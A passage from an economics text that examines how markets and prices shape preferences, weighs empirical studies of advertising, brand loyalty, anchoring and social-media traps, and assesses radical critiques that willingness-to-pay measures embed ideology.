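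These proofs don't depend on private ownership. A planning office that charged too much for parks would have the same effect on people's tastes. To use the theorems against markets, Albert and Hahnel have to show separately that markets systematically set some prices wrong, which they try to do later in the book. Car trips are a likely case, since drivers rarely pay for all the noise and exhaust they cause, and underpricing car trips has much the same effect as overpricing parks. Most liberal economists already want to correct such prices. If the theorems are right, leaving them uncorrected does more harm than economists usually calculate.

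### What the analyst sees

An economist measures the harm done by the park's price after the woman has become a keen driver. He finds that a park visit is worth 12 to her and a car trip 18. At true prices she would buy both, for a surplus of 10. She actually gets 8, so he reports a loss of 2. The true loss is 3, because at true prices she would have cultivated her taste for parks instead and had a surplus of 11. An economist who had studied her earlier, when she still loved parks, would also have been wrong. Taking that taste as fixed, he would have predicted that she would keep visiting and that the overcharge would cause no loss.

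Albert and Hahnel's Theorem 6.8 is that analysts who take preferences as given cannot see the full effects of a wrong price. The people affected cannot see them either if they changed without noticing or have since forgotten the change. When Albert and Hahnel remark that things then look good from inside the system, they mean that people really are getting what they now want. The woman's pleasure in driving is worth the full 18, and her loss is that she could have had more by her own reckoning.

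This result is in some tension with the rest of the model. A woman who chose to become a keen driver because parks were expensive would know exactly what she had given up. She can be unaware of the loss only if she did not plan the change or has forgotten it, but the proof that she changes her tastes assumes that she plans everything. An outside analyst can miss the loss however much she knows, so the tension does not arise in his case.

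### The mainstream reply

Milton Friedman defended taking wants as given on the grounds that psychologists explain wants and economists trace their consequences. A few mainstream economists studied changing tastes, and they mostly concluded that the standard theory could accommodate them. Albert and Hahnel report that Robert Pollak and Peter Hammond saw no threat to the theory's fundamental conclusions, except that judgements about welfare might become impossible. They quote Pollak at length, along with Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who had raised the question in 1971, but give no separate argument of Hammond's.

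Von Weizsäcker studied people who form habits without foreseeing them. He proposed that one basket of goods was better for a person than another if she could reach it through a series of small changes, each of which she would welcome at the time. Pollak replied with the example of a non-smoker who would never agree to smoke three packs a day but might choose half a pack over none, then a whole pack once he was used to half, and so on up to three. By von Weizsäcker's test, the smoker is better off at three packs a day than at none. Pollak thought it more likely that the smoker had failed to understand how habits form. He also showed that, with more than two goods, the ranking von Weizsäcker wanted exists only in special cases.

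The obvious amendment is to ask whether a person would accept a change if she took into account its effects on her later tastes. Von Weizsäcker suggested this himself, and Albert and Hahnel adopt essentially the same test. Pollak agreed that the test would be right for people who recognised those effects, but thought it fitted badly with a theory of demand in which people don't recognise them. Albert and Hahnel answer that welfare economics has always been about what rational people would do, which can be quite different from what people actually do.

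The amended theory gives the right answer about the parks, and it can even use willingness to pay to do so. Before the woman has cultivated either taste, she expects a surplus of 8 if the park charges 14 and 11 if it charges 10. She would therefore pay up to 3, the true loss, to have the price set at cost. Once she has settled into driving, she would pay only 2. So a liberal economist could keep the measure but take it before tastes form, or could compare towns that have charged different prices for long enough to affect people's tastes.

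Pollak did not think economists could usually do this. He distinguished a person's conditional preferences, which rank goods given the habits and circumstances she already has, from unconditional preferences, which also rank those habits and circumstances. He held that judging welfare requires unconditional preferences, but that market behaviour reveals only conditional ones. The driver's purchases show how she ranks parks and cars as a driver, but not whether being a driver is better for her than being a birdwatcher. Pollak also saw that if tastes are malleable enough, the claim that markets give people what they want may mean only that "people come to want what they get". He concluded that economists could say very little about welfare when tastes change.

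Albert and Hahnel think that Pollak was wrong to conclude that markets cannot provide evidence of which habits people prefer. A person's past consumption is fixed when she makes today's choice, but today's consumption will be part of her past tomorrow, and she can choose it with that in mind. If she does, some of her choices are choices between habits. When a woman pays for birdwatching classes because she wants to become someone who enjoys parks, her purchase is evidence of such a preference.

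### What turns on foresight

Albert and Hahnel concede that perfect knowledge of this kind "stretches credulity well beyond the breaking point" as an account of how people behave. They assume it anyway because, if wrong prices do hidden damage even when everyone foresees everything, a defender of the standard theory cannot blame the damage on ignorance. Gintis had refused to assume it because he thought that imagining people who know how it would feel to have any possible set of tastes leaves out too much of human life.

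The three theorems are much less reassuring when people lack foresight, because people can then end up worse off than they could have been even when every price is right. Suppose parks and cars both cost 10, and the woman becomes a keen driver simply because everyone around her drives. Her surplus is 10, when it could have been 11. An analyst who takes her tastes as given sees her buying both things at their true cost and finds no loss.

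A wrong price can also change tastes without anyone planning the change. To a newcomer who has cultivated neither taste, a park visit is worth 12 and a car trip 11. At true prices she would try both. If the park charges 14, she never goes in, and if people acquire tastes through use, she can acquire only a taste for driving. Ordinary habit then produces the same result that Albert and Hahnel proved mathematically by assuming a perfectly rational planner.

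This unplanned route is probably the more common one. Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people usually pick up from those around them without intending to. He allows for exceptions, such as a person who sets out to like classical music after noticing how much its admirers enjoy it. If he is right, we can often learn little from a person's payments about which tastes would have served her best, because she never chose between them.

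Dropping the assumption of foresight also raises the question of who should judge. Gintis suggested that psychological tests might one day identify a person's goals for her own development better than her choices do. This alarmed Albert and Hahnel, though they thought readers might take him to support more than he meant. They believed people have a right to decide what kind of people to become, and they saw this right as the main attraction of the mainstream theory. Assuming foresight let them criticise an economy without appointing anyone to overrule the people in it. A critic who drops the assumption has a more realistic account of how tastes form but needs another way to find out what people would have wanted.

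Childhood may be when others most often shape a person's preferences deliberately and without her knowledge. Parents who have seen bosses reward obedience and punish initiative have a reason to bring up obedient children, and Kohn's findings suggest that what parents learn at work affects what they value at home. The parents may foresee the consequences quite well without the child ever learning that there was a choice. As an adult, she may truthfully tell an economist that she would not give up any of her wages for a job with more freedom.

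## Evidence on how far wants are made

When Galbraith and Hayek argued about how far sellers shape people's wants, neither had good measurements. Economists have since tracked sales in thousands of shops, followed families who moved house, and run experiments with real money. McFadden called it a fundamental assumption that a person's tastes do not depend on her opportunities or choices. The economists' results show that this assumption is false in some cases, though not mainly in the way Galbraith expected.

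### Television advertising for 288 brands

Galbraith pointed to the size of advertising budgets. American firms spent 256 billion dollars on advertising in 2019, 66 billion of it on television. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) compared the television advertising of 288 established packaged goods, such as soft drinks, with their weekly sales in 12,671 American shops from 2010 to 2014.

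Firms advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers instead compared each shop with itself over time, after removing its usual seasonal pattern and monthly changes in national sales. The remaining differences in advertising had little to do with demand. Agencies buy as much as 80 per cent of television time well in advance, often in bulk, and a brand may get more slots in one city than another because they were cheap that week. As a check, the researchers compared shops in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a television market boundary, and got almost the same results.

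They report the effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which present and future sales rise when a brand advertises 1 per cent more. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1 per cent more. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 26 per cent were clearly positive and 7 per cent were clearly negative. Before adjustment for place, season and trend, the median was 0.030, which suggests that about half the apparent effect came from firms advertising to people who would have bought anyway. Averages across earlier published studies had exceeded 0.15, perhaps partly because journals are more likely to publish large effects. Randomised experiments on cable viewers in the 1980s had found an elasticity of 0.05 for established products.

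Most of this advertising lost money at the margin. A brand with the sample's median yearly sales of 341 million dollars and median television budget of 10.5 million would spend 105,000 dollars to advertise 1 per cent more. At an elasticity of 0.014, this would bring in about 48,000 dollars of extra sales and, if the maker keeps 30 cents of each dollar, about 14,000 dollars of profit. Shapiro and colleagues used the same margin to estimate returns for each brand, and put the median return on a week's advertising at minus 88 per cent. They estimate that only a third of brands did better with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with none, although for most brands the figures are too imprecise to be sure. They suggest that managers trust inflated studies, or keep spending because admitting that a campaign failed could cost them their jobs.

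These results count heavily against the idea that a firm can buy whatever demand it wants. They also weaken any argument that large advertising budgets show power over consumers, since firms can evidently spend billions on advertising that mostly fails to persuade. A defender of Galbraith can still point to the quarter of brands with clear effects. The sample also leaves out new products, which people have to hear about before they can want them, and advertising may well have a larger effect on demand for those.

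### What brand sales cannot show

Galbraith cared less about which soft drink people bought than about whether advertising made them want more goods overall, and brand sales are a poor test of that.

Suppose all advertising together leads American households to work longer and spend 2 per cent more. Shops then sell more everywhere, in every month. The adjustment for national changes removes any effect that reaches the whole country at once, and comparing each shop with itself removes any lasting difference between cities where people watch a lot of television and cities where they watch little. The researchers had good reasons for both adjustments, because without them they could have mistaken an economic boom for the effect of a campaign. But with them, the study can detect only effects that differ between places from one month to the next. The researchers also had little variation to work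 with, since the median brand's accumulated stock of advertising varied by only about 3 per cent of its average after the adjustments.

Their main estimates also assume that an advertisement loses a tenth of its effect each week, so half is gone within seven weeks, and they exclude any effect after a year. Letting the rate of decay differ between brands did not produce larger estimated effects on average. But neither set of estimates could detect a liking for soft drinks acquired over twenty years of watching television.

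A brand's sales also don't show whether its new customers switched from a rival or had never bought that kind of product before. Shapiro and colleagues estimated how each brand's sales responded to its main competitor's advertising and found an average effect close to zero, with estimates varying widely in both directions. Most of these estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so we cannot use them to determine how often campaigns enlarge a market and how often they only move sales between brands.

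The brand study does not show whether competing advertisements mostly cancel each other out or together encourage people to spend more in general. To test the larger claim, researchers would need to compare hours worked and money saved across places or periods where the total amount of advertising differed for years.

### Families who moved

Studying tastes that form over decades requires a different method. Suppose a family moves from a city where most people buy one brand of coffee to a city where most people buy another. It now faces the same shelves, prices and advertisements as its new neighbours. If it still shops differently from them, the reason probably lies in its past. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) applied this reasoning to American households, combining records of their packaged-goods purchases with histories of where they had lived.

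About 60 per cent of the gap in brand purchases between the old home and the new closed as soon as people moved. The remaining 40 per cent took more than twenty years to halve. If a brand has 70 per cent of the market in the old city and 30 per cent in the new one, a typical newcomer buys it 46 per cent of the time soon after moving and about 38 per cent of the time more than twenty years later. These brand preferences explain 40 per cent of the geographical variation in market shares, and Bronnenberg and colleagues calculate that the preferences create large barriers for new competitors.

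This is good evidence that people's tastes depend on the economy they have lived in. The families did not choose the brands in either city, yet the brands in both affected what they bought. This may also explain why the brand advertising study found so little effect, since a few extra advertisements in a single month would hardly change a preference that took decades to build.

Sixty per cent of the difference between two cities' shoppers came from what was available to them and disappeared when that changed. The rest need not come from advertising, since people may stay loyal to a brand because their parents bought it or because it was the first to reach their town. The study also concerns which brand of coffee people prefer, which may matter little to their welfare. It does not show that growing up in a commercial society makes people want more coffee, or want it instead of an afternoon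 off.

### Prices that people make up when asked

Economists measuring how much someone values a thing usually assume that the person already has a figure in mind, or at least acts as if she does. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this on 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students looked at six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for it. A chance procedure determined whether a sale took place and on what terms, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

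On average, the fifth of the students with the highest numbers would pay 56 dollars for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers would pay 16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

They may have known too little about keyboards, so in further experiments the researchers played people an unpleasant noise and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Among 90 students, those with social security numbers above the median asked for 5.76 dollars on average, and those below it for 3.55. Both groups asked for more when the noise would last longer. But their social security numbers made no detectable difference to how they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a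 bus or finding that the milk had gone off.

A market did not correct the error either. Researchers asked some small groups of students to consider a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of a dollar. The students in each group then bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the 10-cent groups and the dollar groups did not converge. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups.

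Ariely and colleagues conclude that a demand curve estimated from market data need not reveal what consumers prefer. Someone who makes up her first valuation and then keeps later ones consistent with it may pass every test of consistency that Samuelson and Afriat devised. Ariely and colleagues' results leave step 1 of the argument from payment to value largely intact, since people's rankings stayed stable, but cast doubt on step 2, which infers strength of preference from sums of money. Whoever names the first price could raise what people will pay without changing what they like.

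The size of the effect is doubtful, however. The figures of 56 and 16 dollars come from groups of about eleven people each. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects on the value people placed on ordinary goods and none on the value they placed on simple lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated an experiment with the noise and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A commuter who buys the same ticket every week has probably settled roughly what the time is worth to her. Arbitrary numbers are more worrying in a survey about cancer risks or a distant forest, because people have never had to name a price for these before.

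### An hour in a market

Gintis and Bowles were more interested in what kind of people an economy produces than in which products those people buy. Montesquieu thought that commerce made people's manners gentler, while Marx and Engels thought it left self-interest as the only bond between people. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) investigated the question in a laboratory by measuring people's concern for others before and after they took part in a small market.

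In the first test, each participant made 24 choices between pairs of payments to herself and a stranger. In the second, she made eight decisions about dividing tokens with a stranger. In both, generosity cost her money and could not earn her any in return. Carpenter used her answers to class her as altruistic, cooperative, egoistic or (in the first test only) competitive. Between the two tests, the market group played ten rounds in which four buyers bid for a single item worth 10 units of play money, or 2 real dollars, to each of them. Their average bid rose from 7.6 units in the first round to 9.7 in the last, so by the end the winner kept almost nothing and the losers got nothing. Other participants bargained in pairs, some with the same partner for all ten rounds and some with a new one each time. Another group played a game that penalised generosity, and a control group took the second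 test straight after the first.

Of the 20 people left in the market group after Carpenter dropped those with erratic answers, 11 were cooperative before the market and 7 were cooperative or altruistic after it. Among the 19 who bargained with a fixed partner, the number rose from 3 to 7. Carpenter concludes that competition makes people care less about others and that dealing repeatedly with the same person makes them care more.

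The data support a much weaker conclusion than that. The two groups ended up almost the same, with seven sociable people out of 20 and seven out of 19, and differed mainly in where they started. If the market group had an unusual number of generous scores at the first test by chance, we should expect fewer at the second even if the market had no effect. Nearly half of the control group changed category without playing any game, so the scores clearly vary on their own. Carpenter reports a p-value of 0.03 for the fall in the market group, but his table shows six people becoming less sociable and two becoming more so, and a standard one-sided sign test on those counts gives about 0.14.

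Even after Carpenter's regressions adjust for each person's starting category, the market made people less sociable than bargaining with changing partners did. But the regressions rest on 79 people, and they make his other finding less clear, because a fixed partner now appears to make people more selfish until he also adjusts for how they played and how others treated them. Carpenter argues that participants had not merely learned to play selfishly, because then everyone should have become more selfish, and not everyone did. He also avoided words such as "buyer" that might have suggested to people how to behave. But the second test followed the games in the same session, so nobody knows whether any change lasted until the next day.

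Evidence from outside the laboratory points the other way. Carpenter discusses a comparison of small-scale societies by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which people from groups more involved in markets made more generous offers in a bargaining game. He suggests that these people trade in small markets where everyone knows everyone, as Montesquieu's merchants did. That may be true, but his own experiment is too small to confirm it. Kohn's and Karasek's studies, which followed workers for years, are much better evidence that economic life changes people's character.

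### Paying for everyone to leave

The ten colleagues who each bought a 300-euro handbag might all have preferred an office where nobody had one, but their purchases could not show this. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found a way to test for the same kind of preference about social media.

Researchers first asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average user wanted 59 dollars to give up TikTok and 47 to give up Instagram. By the usual method, these sums measure how much each platform is worth to its users. The researchers then asked the students to value an arrangement in which the other students at their university would deactivate too. The average user was willing to pay 28 dollars for this arrangement for TikTok and 10 for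 Instagram.

These answers stop looking contradictory once we set out the situations the students were comparing. If we count a month in which nobody uses TikTok as zero, the averages imply the following.

| Situation | Value to the average TikTok user, in dollars |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −28 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −87 |

If she left alone, she would go from −28 to −87, so she would want 59 dollars to do it. If everyone left, she would go from −28 to 0, a gain worth 28 dollars to her. She would have much less to miss if her friends had also stopped sharing jokes and gossip.

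Each student's demand for 59 dollars is an accurate answer to a question about her own account. She prefers keeping it to being the only one without it, and she is better off keeping it, so the first three steps from payment to value can all hold. The fourth fails because each answer is about leaving alone, and adding up such answers does not give the value of all the students leaving together. An economist who added up the answers of 1,000 such students would credit TikTok with a benefit of 59,000 dollars a month, when by their own valuations its presence costs them 28,000. Weighting the answers by income would not help, because the error would be the same if the students were all equally rich.

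The usual gap between WTA and WTP may have inflated the 59 dollars somewhat, but it cannot explain the 28 dollars, since students who got a net benefit from the platform would not pay to have everyone stop using it. There are other reasons for caution. Some students may have been paying to protect their friends or because they disapprove of TikTok, which would be commitment in Sen's sense and not a benefit to themselves. Four weeks without a platform is also different from a world in which it never existed, where students might have found another way to share jokes or felt trapped by another platform. And college students may be unusually afraid of being left out.

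### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied people who left a platform individually. They paid randomly chosen American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm elections. The median user had asked for about 100 dollars to do so.

People who deactivated Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the month, they used Facebook over a fifth less than people who had stayed on it, and they asked for up to 14 per cent less to give it up for another four weeks.

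The participants' friends had stayed on Facebook throughout, so a trap like the TikTok one cannot explain why the participants felt better. Perhaps Facebook had become a habit, which a month away weakened. Or perhaps they had expected to miss it more than they did, and corrected their mistake. Either explanation suggests that 100 dollars overstated the benefit. But most of the valuation remained after the month. Somebody who has spent four weeks without Facebook, and still wants more than 80 dollars to do it again, presumably gets something from it that a question about well-being does not measure, such as news of a cousin's wedding.

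### Preferences, beliefs and traps

These findings, which people all call evidence that wants are manufactured, involve different kinds of change. A person's *preferences* have changed if she would now choose differently given the same options and the same beliefs about them. Her *beliefs* have changed if the difference in her choices would disappear once she had the facts right. In a *collective trap*, each person chooses sensibly given what the others do, but all of them would prefer that everyone did something else. Neither preferences nor beliefs need to have changed for this to happen.

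| Finding | Most likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Movers keep their old brands (Bronnenberg and colleagues) | Changed preferences | A lasting belief that the familiar brand is better |
| Less demand for Facebook after a month away (Allcott and colleagues) | Changed beliefs, changed preferences or both | New routines that filled the time |
| Less generosity after a market (Carpenter) | Unclear | Chance differences between small groups |
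| Random numbers shift stated prices (Ariely and colleagues) | No settled valuation to begin with | Small samples that exaggerated the effect |
| Students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok (Bursztyn and colleagues) | Collective trap | Disapproval, or concern for friends |

The advertising study doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because we can't tell from sales figures whether a successful campaign informed people, misled them or gave them a new taste. Shapiro and colleagues' clearest evidence of mistaken beliefs may concern the firms, which kept buying advertisements that cost more than they earned.

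The movers are the best case of changed preferences, but they are not conclusive. Someone who grew up with one brand of coffee may never try another because she believes it is worse. A blind taste test would help to show whether she has a mistaken belief or a real preference. If she picked the new brand and then switched to it, she had only been mistaken. If she still wanted the old one because it reminded her of her mother's kitchen, the preference would be real and she might be right to pay for it.

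Better information would do little for the TikTok users, who already know what they are missing and what they would rather have. Their case also shows a problem with judging a company by what its customers would pay. Suppose the platform made it worse to be absent, say by moving party invitations into the app, so that being the only one without it was worth −97 dollars instead of −87. The average user would then want 69 dollars to leave instead of 59. By the usual measure, the product would have become 10 dollars more valuable, although nobody enjoyed it more.

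## What it means to say the measure embeds ideology

Critics who call willingness to pay ideological may be making any of three charges: that the measure contains a value judgement, that economists hide this judgement, or that the measure favours the existing economic order. Each charge can be true without the others. A food bank that gives every household one parcel, so that a family of six gets no more than a man living alone, has made a value judgement. It hides that judgement if it tells visitors that a computer has worked out what they need, but not if it prints the rule on its door. If it instead gives each household whatever that household got last year, it favours the existing pattern, whether or not it says so.

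Radical economists usually use "ideology" to mean a set of ideas that presents one social order as natural or neutral and so helps to sustain it. To show that WTP is ideological in this sense, a critic has to establish both that economists hide a judgement and that the measure favours the existing order.

### Values inside the concepts

Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist, argued in *The Political Element in the Development of Economic Theory* (1930) that many of the central terms in economics are recommendations phrased as descriptions. For example, an economist who reports that a tariff lowers the welfare of society treats society as a single household, even though the tariff makes some people richer and others poorer. Myrdal at first hoped that economists could remove such judgements and keep a neutral science, but by the time of the 1953 English edition he thought this naive and argued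 that they should state their values openly as premises.

Joan Robinson, a Cambridge economist, complained in *Economic Philosophy* (1962) that utility is "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Utility is what makes people want to buy a good, and the evidence that a good has it is that people want to buy it. Nobody can refute this claim, but "utility" sounds like something worth having more of, so an economist who says that trade raises utility seems to be praising trade. Robinson also noticed that economists had played down the theory's egalitarian side, which is that an extra pound means more to a poor man than to a rich one.

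*Essays on the Fetishism of Commodities*, by the American legal scholar Duncan Kennedy (1985), quotes a common defence from Joseph Schumpeter. Schumpeter held that marginal analysis, the study of what one more unit of something is worth, has no bearing on policy until somebody interprets it politically or ethically. He blamed J. B. Clark for doing so by asserting that it is fair to pay people according to what they add to output. The defence works for a forecast of ticket sales, but a ministry that treats the total of people's payments as a reason to build a railway has already made an ethical interpretation. So WTP, as governments use it, does contain a value judgement, though the other two charges are harder to prove.

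### The argument in five steps

American lawyers developed much of the radical critique. According to the article *Economic Analysis of Law (1973)*, readers took Posner's textbook of that name for a political book promoting one kind of economics. In his reply to Posner, *The Ideology of the Economic Analysis of Law* (1975), the law professor C. Edwin Baker objected that a test that counts only wants backed by money starts from the existing distribution of wealth and favours the wealthiest. In 1981 Kennedy, a leader of the left-wing critical legal studies movement, extended the attack to legal rights in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Entitlement Problems*.

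Combined with the radical economists' arguments about wants, the case runs:

1. An analyst who uses WTP takes people's present rights and wealth as given.
2. The analyst also takes their present preferences as given.
3. The institutions under assessment have helped to produce both.
4. So the results lean towards those institutions.
5. Economists present the results as neutral.

### Who owns the river?

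A factory gains 140 by polluting a river. The residents downstream would together pay 100 for clean water if the factory had the right to pollute. If they had the right to clean water, they would need 180 to give it up.

| Who holds the right | What the efficiency test compares | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | It gains 140, and the residents would pay only 100 to stop it | Pollution |
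| The residents | They need 180, and the factory would pay at most 140 | Clean water |

The river, the factory and the residents' tastes are the same in both rows, and only the law differs. A proposal to clean up the river fails the test where the factory holds the right, and a proposal to pollute it fails where the residents do, so whichever arrangement a country already has will pass.

Who holds the right affects the outcome only when the factory's gain lies between the residents' WTP of 100 and their WTA of 180. If the gain were 90, clean water would have the higher value whoever held the right, and if it were 200, pollution would. So the first premise matters most when WTP and WTA are far apart. With logarithmic utility, differences in wealth alone would produce this gap only if the residents had a combined income of 225 and would pay 44 per cent of it for a clean river. That might be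 true of a village that lives by fishing. In a suburb with a riverside walk, a gap this wide would have to come from something else, such as loss aversion. Giving the residents' figures more weight because they are poor might raise both above the factory's gain of 140, so that clean water had the higher value whoever held the right, but a small weight would leave 140 between them.

Bar-Gill suggests that WTA may be more appropriate when a policy removes an existing entitlement. This helps an official who has to follow the law, but not a court deciding what the law should be. An imaginary auction doesn't avoid the problem either. If a judge treated the river as unowned and asked both sides to bid, the factory would win by 140 to 100, but only because the residents would be bidding without already owning clean water.

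Kennedy (1998) argues in *Law-and-Economics from the Perspective of Critical Legal Studies* that the same difficulty runs through all of private law. Economists call the factory's pollution an externality, a cost that falls on others, but it is one only because no rule makes the factory stop or pay. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that one can describe the dead fish as a cost of having a factory, or limits on the factory as a cost of having a fishery. Judges and legislators constantly choose between such rules, so "the free market" can mean many different sets of rights.

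Economists who advise courts usually examine one rule at a time and hold the others constant. Kennedy objects that the results depend on the order in which the court takes the rules. Suppose the court turns next to night shifts, which are worth 40 to the factory. Residents are richer if they own the right to clean water, and might then pay 45 for quiet nights instead of 35, so the outcome of the noise case would depend on the earlier ruling on the river. Setting all the rules at once would not help, he argues, because many different sets of rules would pass the test.

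In *Senseless Kindness*, Wolcher (2007) concludes that advice based on cost-benefit analysis is only as legitimate as the property rights behind it. He also quotes a reply from the economist Paul Heyne, who agreed that economists take the existing system for granted and said that "it would make no sense to do anything else". Heyne is right about someone planning a railway timetable, but a judge deciding who should own the river cannot take existing property rights for granted, because they are what she has to decide.

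### Wants without causes or reasons

Most economists who use WTP also take present preferences as given. Wolcher points out that they therefore don't ask what caused a preference or what reasons support it. A woman who would pay to keep oil companies out of an Arctic wildlife refuge might explain that her parents raised her to love nature, which is a cause, or that drilling there is wrong, which is a reason. The analyst records only her bid. Wolcher allows that economists might reasonably leave causes to psychologists and historians. He is more troubled by their indifference to reasons, because adding up bids cannot show that a project is right if nobody may question the values behind them.

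Kreitner (2021), in *Anti-preferences*, accepts that governments can sensibly aim to satisfy preferences when people's choices match their preferences and their preferences match their welfare. He argues that even then, the approach leaves important things out. Workers know fairly well how they would trade wages against holidays, so an economist can find out what they would pay for a shorter week. But they answer as people who already sell their time to an employer, and an analyst can add up their answers without asking whether most people should live that way.

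Habit can widen the gap between the two rows of the river table. If the factory has been polluting for forty years, few residents have ever swum there, and they may offer 60 for clean water instead of 100. If the river has always been clean, they may ask for 250 to give it up. In either case, the arrangement does better on the test the longer it lasts.

### Does influence mean favour?

Legislatures and courts plainly helped to produce people's present rights. There is also some evidence that economies help to produce wants, such as the finding that families who moved to a new city were still buying their old city's brands decades later. But the third premise is about the institutions under assessment, and these are often not the ones that formed the wants. When the ministry compares two routes for a railway, neither route can yet have shaped anyone's tastes. The premise is much more plausible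 when somebody uses WTP to defend commercial advertising or wage labour as a whole.

Even then, people may turn against the institutions that formed them. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce the workers who would overthrow it, and people who grow up beside a filthy river sometimes campaign hardest to clean it up. Albert and Hahnel's proofs give a reason to expect wants to drift towards whatever is cheap, so the measure is likely to be biased where people adapt to what they have. But a critic has to show, for each institution, that people have adapted to it.

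Rights have a more predictable effect. Because WTA is usually higher than WTP, a test that starts from present rights makes change in either direction harder to justify, whatever those rights are. In a country whose constitution guaranteed clean rivers, the factory would fail the test. In a country with free public parks, the gains from selling them would have to exceed what people would accept to lose them. The test therefore favours the existing order rather than capitalism as such, though in most countries today the existing order is some form of capitalism.

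Kennedy's own conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. He holds that liberals and conservatives can manipulate the Kaldor-Hicks test as easily as the looser policy arguments it was supposed to replace. If a judge can get either result by choosing which right to presume, the test doesn't consistently favour either side, and the politics come from the judge. Both criticisms can be right about different users. A civil servant who has to start from existing law will get results that favour it, while a judge who is free to choose the starting point can get results that favour either side.

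### Who claims to be neutral?

Kennedy describes economists and lawyers who told judges that their method for finding efficient rules was objective and non-political, and that questions of distribution belonged to the legislature. If the river case is right, a judge would have to make a political choice about who owned what before following this advice.

In *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignity in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, Fellner and Spash (2014) distinguish three uses of consumer sovereignty. Hutt, a classical liberal, valued it because he thought tolerating each other's tastes would help people live together peacefully. Followers of the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises use it to describe how a pure market works, and one of them, J. P. Gunning, claims that economists can judge government intervention without making value judgements. Neoclassical economists, who dominate economics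 today, define efficiency by consumers' preferences and want governments to act against monopolies.

Fellner and Spash call the sovereign consumer a myth that diverts attention from the power of firms and governments. They point to products such as cars and mobile phones, which they say nobody demanded before companies and governments invested heavily in providing them. The charge that economists conceal their values fits Gunning well, but much of Fellner and Spash's own evidence shows other economists stating theirs. They observe that welfare economics explicitly admits value judgements. They also report that Hutt knew rich shoppers had far more votes in the market than poor ones, and therefore called for public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes. The economist Jacob Viner reportedly feared that Hutt's book would give the enemies of consumer sovereignty too much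 ammunition.

Concealment may happen later, when officials use the figures. Bromley (1990), in *The Ideology of Efficiency*, thinks people confuse the objectivity of the analyst with the objectivity of the science. An analyst can add up bids honestly while applying a rule that somebody chose on ethical grounds. Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes how the method appears to turn political conflict into quiet office work on preferences that everyone has supposedly agreed on. Ackerman (2005), in *Priceless Benefits, Costly Mistakes*, accuses the Bush administration of using simplistic economics to give bad policies a seemingly scientific rationale.

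One can check such complaints one document at a time. A study hides a judgement if it reports only that the benefits of polluting the river exceed the costs by 40, but not if it adds that the figure would have been minus 40 if the residents held the right. So the fifth premise is true of only some economists and officials.

### A memo on toxic waste

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo suggesting that the Bank encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. The memo gave three reasons. The cost of pollution that harms health depends on the earnings people lose through illness and death, so it is lowest where wages are lowest. The first units of pollution probably do little damage, so thinly populated countries with clean air could take more of it. And people care more about a clean environment as they grow richer. The memo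 described the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country as "impeccable".

The leaked memo caused an international scandal. Summers said he had intended it as a sardonic provocation. Lant Pritchett, an economist who worked for him, later said that he had written it himself and that whoever leaked it had removed the context and the irony. None of this affects whether the argument is sound, and the irony would have worked only on readers who recognised the argument as one that economists might make.

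The argument from wages counts only lost earnings, not willingness to pay. By that measure a pensioner's death costs nothing, though pensioners will pay a good deal to stay alive. The argument from rising incomes does use willingness to pay. Suppose a rich town would pay 1,000 to get rid of its waste, a poor town would accept 60 to take it, and shipping costs 100. Moving the waste passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, with a net gain of 840.

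Unlike in the river case, the waste probably goes to the poor town whoever holds the right. A right to refuse the waste may let the town bargain for a payment of anything between 60 and 900, whereas without it the town would be paid nothing. But even with the right, the town's price would still be low because it is poor.

A defender of WTP can say that a town which knowingly accepts 500 is better off by its own judgement, and that forbidding the trade would leave it as poor as before. This assumes that the residents understand the risk, that the money reaches them, and that the trade does not harm their grandchildren, none of which follows from the figure of 840. A critic can say that the price of 60 reflects the town's poverty, and that an economist is wrong to read it as a sign that pollution does little harm there. The critic is right, but this does not show that the town would be better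 off without the offer.

### What a critic would put in its place

A defender of WTP can openly state the judgement behind it, that people's own choices should count in proportion to what they would give up. *Efficiency Experts* (2010), a post on the blog The Big Questions, argues that a good policy analysis should start with efficiency but need not end there, and that starting there forces people to be honest about their goals. In its example, Bill Gates likes loud music at night and lives next door to a light sleeper. If Gates values the music more than his neighbour values sleep, a town that still wants to make him turn it down has to say what it cares about besides efficiency.

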